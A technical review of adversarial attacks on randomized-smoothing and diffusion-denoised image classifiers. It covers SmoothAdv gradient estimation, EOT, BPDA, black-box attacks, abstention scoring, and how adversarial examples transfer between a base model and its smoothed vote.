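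The figure of 90 somewhat overstates the imbalance, because a probability close to zero is hard to move. With two classes, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the gap between the two logits. In terms of the logit gaps, the average loss puts about 10 times as much weight on the copy that is already wrong, while SmoothAdv puts about 9 times as much on the other copy.

SmoothAdv's gradients can still vanish. If the right class has a probability of 0.9999 on every noisy copy, p(1 − p) is about 0.0001 and the attacker has almost no gradient to follow, just as with cross-entropy on a clean pass.

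The averaged probabilities can also disagree with the vote. Suppose there are two classes, and the right class has probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.01 on three noisy copies. The average is 0.37, so the attack appears to have succeeded, but the right class still wins the vote by two to one. The attacker therefore has to check the final image against the vote. Salman, Yang and colleagues found that attacking the averaged probabilities did produce good adversarial examples for the vote. They also suggest multiplying the logits by a constant to make the probabilities more like votes. A larger constant would bring the loss closer to the real target but make it harder to optimise, and they leave open whether this would improve the attack.

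### Estimating the gradient

The attacker cannot average over all possible noise, so SmoothAdv draws m noise samples δ₁, …, δ_m and uses

∇[−log((1/m) Σ F(x′ + δᵢ)_y)].

This estimate approaches the true gradient as m grows, but it is biased for any finite m because the expected logarithm of a sample average differs from the logarithm of the true mean. For example, if the right class has probability 0.9 on half of all noisy copies and 0.01 on the other half, the true loss is −log 0.455, or 0.79. The estimated loss averages 2.36 with m = 1 and 1.57 with m = 2, and with m = 128 its average is within 0.01 of the true value. At m = 1, the expected loss is the average loss that SmoothAdv was designed to replace.

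The bias probably does little harm. Taking the logarithm divides the gradient of the averaged probability by a positive number, which has no effect if the attacker rescales every step to a fixed length. Random error in the gradient's direction matters more, and it also shrinks as m grows.

Salman, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of m by attacking the CIFAR-10 smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues with 20 steps of PGD. With m = 1, SmoothAdv was weaker than ordinary PGD aimed at the base classifier. It became stronger as m increased, but did not noticeably improve beyond m = 128. At that setting, 20 steps take 2,560 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 20 for the same attack without noise. This value was found on small images and noise-trained networks, so an attacker should recheck it for a diffusion denoiser or for ImageNet.

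The attacker can draw new noise at every step or keep the same m samples throughout. Salman, Yang and colleagues keep the same samples, on the intuition that this stabilises the attack. With fixed samples, the attacker optimises one unchanging function, so an increase in the loss is progress on those samples. Fixed samples would also help Auto-PGD, whose step-size rule compares the loss from one step to the next. However, the resulting image may fool the classifier on those m noisy copies and few others, especially when m is small. Fresh noise avoids this, but makes the attack's direction vary more between steps. Either way, the final test needs noise that the attacker has not used.

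### Attacking without the network's gradients

It is also possible to estimate the gradient of the averaged probability without differentiating the network. Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian variables, gives

∇E[F(x′ + δ)_y] = E[(δ/σ²) · F(x′ + δ)_y].

To estimate the gradient, the attacker multiplies each noise sample by the probability F gives the right class under that noise, divides by σ² and averages the results. The attacker then moves the input away from the noise that makes the right class more likely. The estimate is unbiased and works even if F returns only 0 or 1, so the attacker can target the vote itself. But Salman, Yang and colleagues found the attack quite weak and suspect that the estimate varies too much.

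A rough calculation shows why estimating the gradient from the network's outputs alone takes so many samples. Take a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.25 and suppose the network classifies half the noisy copies correctly. The theory behind the certificate limits the true gradient to a length of about 0.4/σ, or 1.6. The random error in the estimate has a length of about √(d/2m)/σ, where d is the number of pixel values and m is the number of samples per step. With d = 3,072 and m = 128, that is about 14, almost nine times the maximum length of the true gradient. Reducing the error to 1.6 would take nearly 10,000 samples per step, or over 470,000 for a 224×224 ImageNet image. Differentiating the network avoids most of this error because each backward pass computes how every pixel value affects the output for that noisy copy.

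### Expectation over transformation

SmoothAdv is closely related to expectation over transformation (EOT), a general technique that attacks a randomised model by averaging gradients over many random draws. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) studied nine uncertified defences from one conference and applied EOT to the randomised ones. Seven of the nine relied on a form of gradient masking.

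"PGD with EOT" does not fully specify an attack on a vote. Averaging the cross-entropy gradients gives the gradient of the average loss, while averaging the probabilities first gives SmoothAdv. Liu and Wei (2025) note in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that the two are not equivalent for cross-entropy and that the original EOT work does not discuss the difference.

They also argue that EOT is a poor test of a randomised defence that runs only once. The attacker optimises against the average over many draws, but the defender uses only one, so in their view EOT is a transfer attack. They tested this on a diffusion model that cleans images over many steps. Attacks tailored to two different fixed noise draws produced changes with a correlation of only 0.08, and the correlation between an EOT attack and one tailored to the actual draw was 0.17. Accuracy fell much further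 when they used the same known noise for both the attack and the test.

Whether this counts against EOT depends on what the attacker knows. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker cannot see the state of the random number generator, and fixes the noise only to measure how much of a defence's robustness comes from randomness. Under that assumption, the best attack on a single noisy pass is one that makes the model wrong on as many draws as possible, so a low correlation with an attack that knows the draw is expected. The fixed-noise test instead measures how robust the denoiser and classifier are as one deterministic function.

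The objection does not apply when the defender takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. The defender then averages over the noise too, so the attacker's average is close to the real target.

### Approximating the denoiser

A one-step denoiser adds only one network to the backward pass, so an attacker can usually compute the full gradient. Some defences run a diffusion model for many steps, and the attacker has to backpropagate through all of them. This takes a lot of computation, and Croce and colleagues warn that gradients can vanish or explode over many iterations.

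A common shortcut is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real denoiser in the forward pass but replaces it with a simpler function in the backward pass, often the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. With the identity function, the attacker calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the denoised image and applies it directly to the original image. BPDA was designed for defences with parts that cannot be differentiated, where some approximation is unavoidable.

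The identity is a reasonable stand-in only if the denoiser changes the image very little. But Liu and Wei found that purification with a multi-step diffusion model on CIFAR-10 increased the average ℓ2 distance between adversarial images and the originals from 1.08 to 3.64. The identity also omits the term σJv, so the attacker may use much of the budget on changes that the denoiser removes. Croce and colleagues note that this form of BPDA can be weaker when a defence runs for many iterations.

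Using full gradients can make an attack much stronger. In one re-evaluation that Liu and Wei describe, PGD with EOT and full gradients reduced the estimated accuracy of a diffusion defence from about 71% to 47%. An attack on a one-step denoised classifier that treats the denoiser as the identity in the backward pass is therefore weaker and saves little computation.

### Attacks that see only the answers

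*Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tests three black-box attacks on smoothed ImageNet classifiers, allowing up to 2,000 queries per image. All three start from an image that the model already misclassifies and try to bring it closer to the original. They find the decision boundary by binary search, repeatedly querying the midpoint between a correctly classified image and a misclassified one and keeping the half that contains the change of class. One of the attacks, HopSkipJumpAttack, then queries noisy copies of the boundary point to estimate the boundary's orientation there.

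A sampled vote disrupts the binary search because its answers near the boundary are partly random. Suppose the right class wins 45% of noisy passes at some point, so the ideal vote is wrong there. A vote of 11 passes returns the right class about 37% of the time, but a vote of 1,001 returns it less than 0.1% of the time. One misleading answer sends the search into the wrong half, and later queries do not correct it. The search then returns a point that is not on the boundary, which also makes the estimate of the boundary's direction less accurate. Maho and colleagues report that HopSkipJumpAttack sometimes crashed because every noisy copy gave the same answer.

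They found that votes over fewer samples resisted all three attacks better. RayS, which depends least on the binary search, was less affected than the other two. This is evidence about these attacks more than about the smoothed classifier, because drawing fewer samples does not move the ideal boundary or remove any adversarial examples. An attacker who knew about the randomness could repeat each query near the boundary and take the majority answer, though this would use more queries.

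### What counts as success?

A sampled vote can give different answers for the same image, so an attack on it needs an explicit criterion for success. Maho and colleagues count an attack as successful if the vote is wrong with at least a chosen probability, such as 80%. Salman, Yang and colleagues count an image as robust only if the vote returns the right class without abstaining, so an attack also succeeds if it forces an abstention.

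Counting abstentions makes small votes look weaker. A vote of 100 abstains at a 66–34 split, while a vote of 10,000 abstains only once the right class falls to about 51.6%. The attacker therefore needs a smaller change to beat the smaller vote, even though the ideal smoothed classifier is the same. Salman, Yang and colleagues found that attacked accuracy rose with N, which they attribute to fewer abstentions. An attacked accuracy for a vote is hard to interpret without N and the rule for abstentions.

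### Signs of a weak attack

The simplest way to check an attack is to give it more computation. If accuracy keeps falling as the attacker adds steps, the original attack used too few. A flat curve doesn't show that the attack is as strong as it could be, because PGD with a badly chosen step size also levels off. The attacker should also vary the step size and the loss and, when attacking a vote, increase m until accuracy stops falling.

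Restarting an attack from different random points can find adversarial examples that a single run misses. But repeatedly testing a randomised model can make an attack look stronger than it is. If a noisy pass is wrong 10% of the time on an unaltered image, ten tests will produce at least one error 65% of the time. The attacker should therefore choose the best candidate first, then score it once on fresh noise.

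Running an attack with a very large budget tests whether it works, because the correct result is known. With an ℓ∞ budget of half the range from black to white, the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The attacker can also choose images that fool the classifier more often than grey does, so a working attack should bring accuracy to about zero. If accuracy stays high, the attack is probably following misleading gradients.

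For a vote, certified accuracy gives a lower bound against which to check the attack. If attacked accuracy on the same images and at the same budget falls below it by more than sampling error and abstentions can explain, the code probably contains a mistake. If attacked accuracy is only slightly above certified accuracy, the attack is close to the strongest possible. A wide gap may mean that the attack is weak or that the certificate understates the vote's robustness. Salman, Yang and colleagues judged their attacks by this gap, which narrowed as m increased.

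An attack that uses less information should not beat one that uses more. Croce and colleagues examined a defence with a reported accuracy of 79.2%. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class, reduced that accuracy to 66.6%, so the earlier evaluation had missed adversarial examples.

Transfer attacks can expose the same problem. Croce and colleagues tested SODEF, a defence that adds a layer based on a differential equation to a network already trained to resist attacks. Its designers had reported 57.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using AutoAttack both directly and as a transfer attack. Croce and colleagues ran Auto-PGD against the original network and submitted the resulting images to SODEF. Accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below the original network's 53.9% under AutoAttack. A direct attacker could have submitted the same images, so the direct attack had failed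 to find them.

When Croce and colleagues transferred AutoAttack's own output instead, SODEF scored 60.9%. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, which happens often on a robust network, so most of the transferred images were clean. It also doesn't try to increase the source model's confidence in the wrong class after succeeding, so an image may end up only just across that model's decision boundary. A better transfer test runs Auto-PGD on every image and keeps increasing the loss after the source model makes a mistake.

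## Which model holds up better when attacked directly?

No published experiment appears to settle whether a denoised base classifier or the smoothed classifier that votes over its predictions holds up better under direct attack. A short search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that attacks both models with the same weights, images and budget. Separate studies have attacked either the vote or a single denoised pass, and their results help narrow down the answer.

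### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison uses the same denoiser, classifier and timestep for both models, so that they differ only in the smoothed model's majority vote. The tester also has to say whether the single-pass model receives added noise. If it does, its accuracy under attack is an average over noise draws, which can be much lower than the accuracy of a large vote on the same images.

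The norm and the budget have to match as well. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) certify classifiers under the ℓ2 norm but attack them under ℓ∞, so the certified and attack results describe different threats. On a 224×224 colour image, an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 allows a change with an ℓ2 length of up to about 4.6, about nine times the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

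Certified accuracy and attacked accuracy are not comparable, even at the same norm and budget. *DRIFT* (2025) lists the attacked accuracy of its own defence beside the certified accuracy of smoothed classifiers at the same ℓ2 radii, and warns against treating the two as equivalent. The comparison favours the attacked defence, because attacked accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy and certified accuracy is a lower bound.

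The comparison should use each model's accuracy on the same full set of test images. Some papers instead report an attack success rate, which leaves out images that the model got wrong before the attack. Suppose a single-pass model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly before an attack and 60 afterwards, while a vote classifies 70 correctly before and 50 afterwards. The attack succeeds on 33% of the images the single pass originally got right and 29% of those the vote got right. The vote looks more robust by this measure, but it gets ten fewer images right under attack. Reporting accuracy both with and without the attack avoids this confusion.

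Each model also needs an attack designed for it. In *DRIFT*, for example, one version of the defence kept 75.66% accuracy on one network under an attack that ignored the defence, but less than 10% on all four networks tested under an adaptive attack.

Each step of an attack on the smoothed classifier's vote uses m noisy passes, so an attack on the base model with the same number of steps uses less computation. Reducing m to make the computation equal would severely weaken the attack on the vote. It is fairer to give the attack on the base model the same total computation, which at m = 128 is enough for 128 runs from different starting points.

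### Scoring abstentions

A vote can abstain and a clean pass normally cannot, so the scoring rule can decide which model wins. Suppose that after an attack on 100 images the two models give these answers:

| | Right | Abstains | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pass | 64 | 0 | 36 |
| Vote | 58 | 14 | 28 |

The clean pass scores 64%. The vote scores 58% if abstentions count as errors, 72% if they count as successful defences, and 67% (58 out of 86) if they are left out, so the clean pass wins only under the first rule. The first two rules produce different winners whenever the clean pass's score lies between the vote's share of right answers and that share plus its share of abstentions.

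Neither rule is right for every use. If a person reviews the images the system declines to classify, an abstention is much less harmful than a wrong answer, although an attacker who forces many abstentions can overwhelm the reviewers. But if abstaining counts as success, a vote that always abstains scores 100%. The single-pass model should then be allowed to abstain too, for example when its highest class probability is below a threshold. It is safest to report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

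Smoothed classifiers can abstain often enough to matter. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues report how often the certification procedure abstained on CIFAR-10 images with no attack. Among the classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, the rate was 15.2% for the one with the best certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, and 29.5% for the one with the best at a radius of 1.0. For the classifiers of Salman, Yang and colleagues, the rates were 3.3% and 5.8%. The prediction procedure tends to abstain less often.

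### The experiments

Four experiments provide most of the direct evidence. The first three predate 2025 and use no denoiser.

| Experiment | What ran | σ | Budget | Attack and m | N | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Vote, noise-trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.25 | ℓ2, 1.5 or 2 times each image's certified radius | 20 steps of PGD on the average loss, m = 1,000 | 100,000 to certify | Partly: aimed at the vote, with a poor loss |
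| Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019 | Votes, noise-trained ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.12 to 1.0, best at each budget | ℓ2, a range of budgets | 20 steps of SmoothAdv, m from 1 to 128 | 100,000 | Yes |
| Maho and colleagues, 2022 | Votes, ResNet-50 with and without noise training, 200 ImageNet images | 0.05 to 0.25 | None: they measured the ℓ2 change needed | Three black-box attacks, up to 2,000 queries, no gradients | Several sizes | No |
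| *Beyond Classification*, 2025 | Apparently one noisy pass, diffusion denoiser and DINOv2, PascalVOC | About 0.02 and 1.0 | ℓ∞, 3/255 | 50 steps of PGD and two other attacks, one noise draw per step | No vote reported | Yes, when the attack uses the defender's noise level |

### White-box attacks on votes

Cohen and colleagues tested how far a smoothed classifier's robustness extends beyond its certified radius. They attacked each correctly classified image with a budget of 1.5 or 2 times its certified radius, and found adversarial examples for some images at both settings. For those images, the certified radius was at least two thirds of the distance to an adversarial example at the smaller budget, and at least half at the larger one.

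The images on which the attack failed are less informative. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that they were not maximising the quantity an attacker cares about, and they left effective attacks on votes to others. The step size also limited the attack. The largest radius the procedure could certify at σ = 0.25 was about 0.98, and doubling it gives a budget of nearly 2.0. Twenty steps of length 0.1 cover at most 2.0, so on the most robust images the attacker could reach the edge of the budget only by moving in an almost straight line.

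Cohen and colleagues also attacked an undefended network of the same architecture, trained only on clean images. They used DeepFool, which treats the decision boundary as locally flat and moves the image towards it. They report that the smoothed classifier was substantially more robust than the undefended network. This is strong evidence, because they compared a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's robustness with an upper bound on the undefended network's. But the two systems differ in their training data as well as in whether they use a vote, so it is still unclear how robust the noise-trained network would be if it classified each image once, without added noise.

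Diffusion denoised smoothing has the same gap. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet certificates show that the vote is far more robust than the standard classifier on its own, but they do not cover a clean pass through the denoiser. Attacking a clean pass would not take an especially large amount of computation. AutoAttack uses up to about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries per image, which is comparable to the 10,000 noisy passes that Carlini and colleagues used to certify each image.

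Salman, Yang and colleagues used SmoothAdv to attack Cohen and colleagues' smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers, but they show the accuracies under attack only as curves. They also trained new classifiers on SmoothAdv examples, and report that the new classifiers' certified accuracy was higher than the older ones' accuracy under attack. If that holds at every attack budget, the new classifiers' certified accuracy is an upper bound on the older ones' accuracy under attack.

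| ℓ2 budget | Certified accuracy, noise-trained vote (%) | Ceiling on its attacked accuracy (%) | Largest possible gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 73 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 58 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 38 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 29 | 16 |
| 2.0 | 7 | 18 | 11 |

At a budget of 0.5, the best of the older votes therefore gets between 43% and 58% of images right under the strongest possible attack. This range is fairly narrow, so the certificate accounts for most of these votes' robustness. Salman, Yang and colleagues count abstentions as errors, which makes the attack look slightly stronger than if only wrong answers counted.

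They also ran PGD on the base classifier, but they scored the resulting images on the smoothed classifier's vote. The results therefore measure how well the attack transfers to the vote and don't give the base classifier's accuracy under attack.

### Training the base classifier to resist attack

Ordinary adversarial training produces a network that resists attacks on a clean pass. The trainer repeatedly finds adversarial examples for the network and trains it to classify them correctly. Using such a network to cast the votes would be the obvious approach if robustness on a clean pass automatically made the vote robust.

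Salman, Yang and colleagues compared SmoothAdv training with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Both methods used two attack steps, with training budgets from 0.25 to 2.0 and noise levels from 0.12 to 1.0. After smoothing, the best networks trained on SmoothAdv examples had noticeably higher certified accuracy at every radius.

They say that ordinary adversarial training gives good accuracy under attack but does not optimise the network for smoothing. This fits with the fact that a clean pass and a noisy pass test the network on very different inputs. A defender who runs one clean pass may therefore want different training from one who takes a vote. The experiment does not show which defender does better, because it reports only certified accuracy for a vote. Comparing them would also require an attack on a clean pass through each network.

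SmoothAdv training also helped on ImageNet, raising certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56%. Later work on diffusion denoisers, including the 2025 system of Hedayatnia and colleagues, focuses mainly on certified accuracy, so the denoised base classifier's accuracy under attack is largely unmeasured.

### Black-box attacks reward different settings

A defender who wants large certificates chooses a high noise level and a large N. Maho and colleagues found that neither helped against their three black-box attacks. They measured robustness as the average ℓ2 change each attack needed.

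An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 3% in accuracy when smoothed at σ = 0.05 and 12% at σ = 0.15, but the attacks needed only slightly larger changes to the input at the higher noise level. A noise-trained ResNet-50 smoothed at σ = 0.25 had larger certified radii than the ordinary network at σ = 0.15, but about the same accuracy and robustness. Against RayS, one of the three attacks, the smoothed noise-trained network was less robust than an ordinary ResNet-50 without smoothing.

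Votes over fewer noisy passes also resisted the attacks better, so a low σ and a small N looked best in practice. But a defender can certify very little with those settings. At σ = 0.05, a defender cannot certify a radius above 0.16 even with 10,000 noisy passes.

The attacks needed changes at least 30 times as large as the certified radius. Most of this gap probably reflects weak attacks, rather than robustness of the vote beyond what the certificates guarantee. The white-box attack of Cohen and colleagues found adversarial examples within twice the certified radius for some images, on the same kind of noise-trained network at the same σ.

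The success criterion widens the gap a little. Maho and colleagues required 80% of the individual noisy passes to be wrong, as a shortcut for testing whether the vote was wrong 80% of the time. A vote over 100 passes is already wrong 80% of the time when about 55% of passes are wrong, so the shortcut makes the attacker perturb the input more than necessary.

The advantage of a small N is also doubtful, because none of the three attacks was designed to handle random answers. Choosing σ and N based on these results would therefore be risky. The results do show that the certified radius poorly predicts how a smoothed classifier performs against these attacks.

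### Why a vote can move the boundary either way

Maho and colleagues also give a geometric reason why smoothing might help or hurt. They approximate the probability that noise carries an image across the base classifier's decision boundary. For an image at a distance βσ from the boundary, the probability is roughly

Φ(−β) × ∏ 1/√(1 + βκᵢ),

where the κᵢ measure how much the boundary curves in each of the d − 1 directions along it, in units scaled to the noise. The smoothed classifier's boundary lies where this probability is one half. If the base classifier's boundary is flat, every κᵢ is zero and the two boundaries coincide.

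Smoothing makes an image less robust if the region of the right class bulges outwards, because noise tends to carry nearby images out of that region, which moves the vote's boundary closer to the original image. It makes the image more robust if the region of the wrong class bulges towards it, because much of the noise misses that region and the vote's boundary moves further away.

Even very slight curvature in the base model's boundary can shift the smoothed classifier's boundary substantially, because images have so many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. If the base model's boundary is a sphere with a radius of about 1,500σ, it is almost flat over the distance an attacker can move, but the smoothed classifier's boundary still shifts by σ. At σ = 0.25, that is half of the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Whether the shift helps the defender depends on which class is inside the sphere.

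Maho and colleagues show one image where smoothing helps. A white-box attack on the base classifier, a ResNet-50, found the nearest adversarial example it could, and the smoothed classifier did not change its answer until about 4.0 further along the same line. This is encouraging for smoothing, but the attack chose that line to fool the base classifier, and an attack on the smoothed classifier could look for a closer adversarial example.

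### A single denoised pass under attack

In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues attacked DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, with a one-step diffusion denoiser in front of it. They ran the denoiser at timesteps 10 and 396, which correspond to σ of about 0.02 and 1.0 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale under the diffusion model's usual noise schedule. The attacker either ignored the denoiser or included it in the attack, drawing new noise at every step. The table gives classification accuracy on PascalVOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs, for the smallest of three DINOv2 models under 50 steps of PGD.

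| Denoising used by the attacker at each step | No denoiser (%) | Low-noise defence (%) | High-noise defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.9 | 95.5 | 80.6 |
| None | 0.0 | 46.3 | 79.4 |
| Low noise | 0.0 | 0.0 | 79.8 |
| High noise | 93.3 | 93.1 | 64.5 |
| Random level between the two | 30.3 | 34.2 | 73.1 |

The low-noise defence fails completely against an attacker who uses the same noise level, even though its noise has a standard deviation of about six brightness levels, twice the largest change the attacker may make to any value. The attacker can succeed with smaller changes because it chooses the direction of each one to affect the classifier, while the noise is random.

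Breaking the defence hardly required a custom attack on the denoiser. Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), which applies random shifts, flips, rotations and other transformations while building the adversarial example, reduced the low-noise defence's accuracy to 2.2% without using the denoiser. PGD without the denoiser had left accuracy at 46.3%, so that result was a sign of a weak attack.

The high-noise defence is more robust, but it loses 14 points of accuracy even without an attack. Attacks using high-noise diffusion fail against the undefended model and the low-noise defence, but they are the most effective ones against the high-noise defence. PGD reduced its accuracy to 64.5%, SIA to 66.6% and MI-FGSM, a version of PGD with momentum, to 67.0%. These results, from Belousov and colleagues' own table, contradict their conclusion that such attacks are ineffective whatever the defence.

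The other tasks follow the same pattern under PGD at the matching noise level. For segmentation, which assigns a class to each pixel, the low-noise defence's score fell from 79.0 to 12.4 and the high-noise defence's from 61.3 to 52.4. For retrieving photographs of the same building, the scores fell from 83.8 to 0.5 with low noise and from 62.0 to 54.6 with high noise.

The 64.5% accuracy probably overstates the defence's robustness. The attacker used only one noise draw per step, and Salman, Yang and colleagues found that SmoothAdv needed far more draws to be effective against a vote. Using fresh noise at each of the 50 steps averages out some of the noise, but at σ = 1.0 each gradient is still likely to be very noisy. Repeating the attack with more draws per step and more steps would show how far the accuracy can fall.

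The evaluation does not report a vote, so this figure cannot be compared with a certified lower bound. Even with a vote, a certificate could not cover the whole ℓ∞ budget, which allows an ℓ2 change of up to 4.6. At σ = 1.0, the largest radius that 100,000 noisy passes can certify is about 3.8.

The single-pass figure also doesn't determine how a vote would have done. Suppose a defender took large votes on the same attacked images, and 64.5% of all noisy passes were right. The right class could have a majority on every image, with about 64.5% of the passes each time. It could also have a majority on only 29% of images, if it won every pass on those and just under half on the rest. An attacker aiming at the vote would also have chosen different changes, trying to push the right class's share of passes below one half on as many images as possible.

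### Comparisons from 2026

Dhar and colleagues come closer to comparing voting models with single-pass models, although the models do not share weights. They tested Adaptive Randomized Smoothing (ARS), a variant of smoothing, and an ordinary adversarially trained network as baselines for their own defence. The table gives accuracies on four medical image datasets under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

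| Images | Adversarially trained network, no attack / attacked (%) | ARS, no attack / attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 89.1 / 74.2 | 84.8 / 72.8 |
| Colon tissue | 92.2 / 76.3 | 86.8 / 74.6 |
| Skin lesions | 75.2 / 54.2 | 69.8 / 52.7 |
| Retinas | 78.2 / 58.3 | 72.9 / 57.6 |

The adversarially trained network is slightly more accurate under attack than ARS, the smoothed classifier, on all four datasets. The differences are under 2 points, which is less than the standard deviation of about 3 to 4 points between repeated runs. ARS loses less accuracy to the attack on every dataset because it is less accurate without the attack. Reporting only this loss could therefore make ARS look more robust, even though it classifies fewer attacked images correctly.

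These attacked accuracies are also far above the certified ones. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, ARS certified at most 34.1% of chest X-rays at any of three noise levels. The 8/255 attack allows changes with a much larger ℓ2 norm on an image of ordinary size, yet ARS still classified 72.8% of X-rays correctly under it. The certificate may be very conservative here, or the attack may have found few of the adversarial examples that exist. An ℓ2 attack on ARS with a radius of 1.0 would give an accuracy directly comparable to the certified one.

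The closest thing to a matched comparison between a base model and its smoothed version comes from outside image classification. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports results for a language-model-based detector of malicious network traffic, with and without smoothing. At σ = 0.25 and N = 200, smoothing lowered the attack success rate in every case measured, by an average of 7.5 percentage points on one dataset and 3.6 on another.

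The gains are modest, and they come from a transfer attack that was not designed for the vote. An adaptive attack might reduce or reverse them. The success rates also count only the samples that each model classified correctly before the attack, so they do not show which model classifies more attacked traffic correctly overall.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* also reports gaps of up to 30 points between attacked and certified accuracy, and attributes them to the small number of noisy passes used for certification. More passes would raise the certified figures somewhat, but would not remove two other differences between the measurements. The attack uses an ℓ∞ budget while the certificate uses an ℓ2 radius of the same numerical value, and certified accuracy counts all samples while attacked accuracy excludes those the model misclassified before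 the attack.

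## Do adversarial examples for one model fool the other?

A smoothed classifier and its base classifier share every weight, so an image altered to fool one might well fool the other. In theory, adversarial examples should transfer both ways if the base classifier is close to linear over the distance the noise covers. Otherwise, examples made for the smoothed classifier should fool the base classifier, run without added noise, more often than the reverse. Few experiments test this on a model and its own smoothed version. Most fit the theory, but one found almost no transfer in either direction at a high noise level.

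### The smoothed gradient is an average

SmoothAdv replaces the vote count with the averaged probability of the right class, G(x)_y = E[F(x + δ)_y]. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) calls this soft smoothing, and calls a vote hard smoothing. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

∇G(x)_y = E[∇F(x + δ)_y].

An attack on a clean pass starts from the gradient of F at x, while an attack on the smoothed classifier's vote uses the gradients at noisy copies of x, which are much further from x than the attacker is allowed to move it.

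If F is linear over this whole region, its gradient is constant there and the two attacks move in the same direction. G(x) then equals F(x), and an adversarial example for one model also fools the other.

The two attacks can diverge if the gradient changes sharply within the noise distance. Suppose that the base classifier's margin, the score of the right class minus that of its closest rival, is

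margin = 1 − a − 1.2 sin(2πb/0.25),

where a and b are distances from the original image in two perpendicular directions. The margin falls steadily along a and ripples along b. At the original image it is 1, and it is about 30 times as steep along b as along a. An attack on the clean pass therefore moves almost entirely along b and succeeds quickly, because at b ≈ 0.06 the margin is −0.2.

Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies a ripple of wavelength λ by exp(−2π²σ²/λ²). With σ = 0.25 and λ = 0.25, that factor is about 3 in a billion, so the averaged margin reduces to 1 − a. The example made for the clean pass has barely moved along a, and about 83% of noisy passes still give the right class. A ripple with ten times the wavelength would keep 82% of its height. Smoothing therefore removes only detail that is fine compared with the noise, and the two models' gradients should agree better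 at lower noise levels.

An attack on the vote has to raise a above 1. At a = 1.05 and b = 0, the margin on a clean pass is −0.05, so this example fools both models. But the ripple could also raise the clean-pass margin. If the sine were −1 at that point, the margin would be 1.15, and the attacker would have to reach a = 2.2 to be sure of fooling the clean pass whatever the value of the sine. Examples made for the vote are therefore likely, but not certain, to transfer to the clean pass if they go well past the vote's boundary.

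The denoiser expects noisy inputs, so passing it a clean image may also make the base model's gradients differ from those of the smoothed classifier. This could hinder transfer in both directions, even if the base classifier's output has no small-scale fluctuations.

The certificate limits how often adversarial examples for the clean pass can fool the vote, regardless of the gradients. With an ℓ2 budget below 0.5, at most 28.9% of altered images could fool the ideal ImageNet vote of Carlini and colleagues, apart from a small sampling error, even if all of them fooled the clean pass. No comparable guarantee limits transfer from the vote to the clean pass.

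### Averaged gradients and transfer between networks

Most experiments on averaged gradients test whether adversarial examples made for one network fool another with different weights, not whether they transfer from a network to its own smoothed version. The experiments are still useful here because they show whether averaging gradients over noise removes details specific to the source network.

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) replaced each gradient in a standard attack with the average gradient over noisy copies of the image. The noise had a standard deviation of 15 brightness levels, or about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 15/255 and were tested on 5,000 ImageNet images that all the networks classified correctly. The ordinary attack took 100 steps and the averaged attack took 5 steps with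 20 noisy copies each, so both computed 100 gradients per image. The table gives the share of altered images that fooled the second network.

| Source and target | Ordinary gradient (%) | Averaged gradient (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152 | 50.1 | 80.6 |
| ResNet-34 to VGG-19 | 49.1 | 74.5 |
| VGG-19 to DenseNet-121 | 27.1 | 57.5 |
| VGG-13 to VGG-19 | 90.6 | 96.4 |

Some of this gain might come from taking fewer steps, because a long attack can overfit to its source. But in a CIFAR-10 test where both attacks took five steps, transfer from a ResNet-20 to a DenseNet still rose from 85.9% to 97.6% with averaging. When the source was LeNet, a much less accurate network, averaging raised transfer to the ResNet-20 only from 30.8% to 31.7%, perhaps because LeNet had learned too little in common with the better networks.

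Wu and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the source's gradient and the target's, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity rose steadily as they averaged over more noisy copies, because averaging shrinks the parts of the gradients that differ between copies. For example, if the gradient at each noisy copy is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated part five times as long, a single gradient has a similarity of about 0.20 with the shared direction, an average of 20 has 0.67, and an average of 100 has 0.89.

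For one image, they split ResNet-34's gradient into the averaged direction and a remainder perpendicular to it. A small change along either one fooled ResNet-34. A small change along the averaged direction also fooled DenseNet-121, but even a large change along the remainder did not. The ripple example shows the same pattern, although the second model here is a different network, not a smoothed version of the first.

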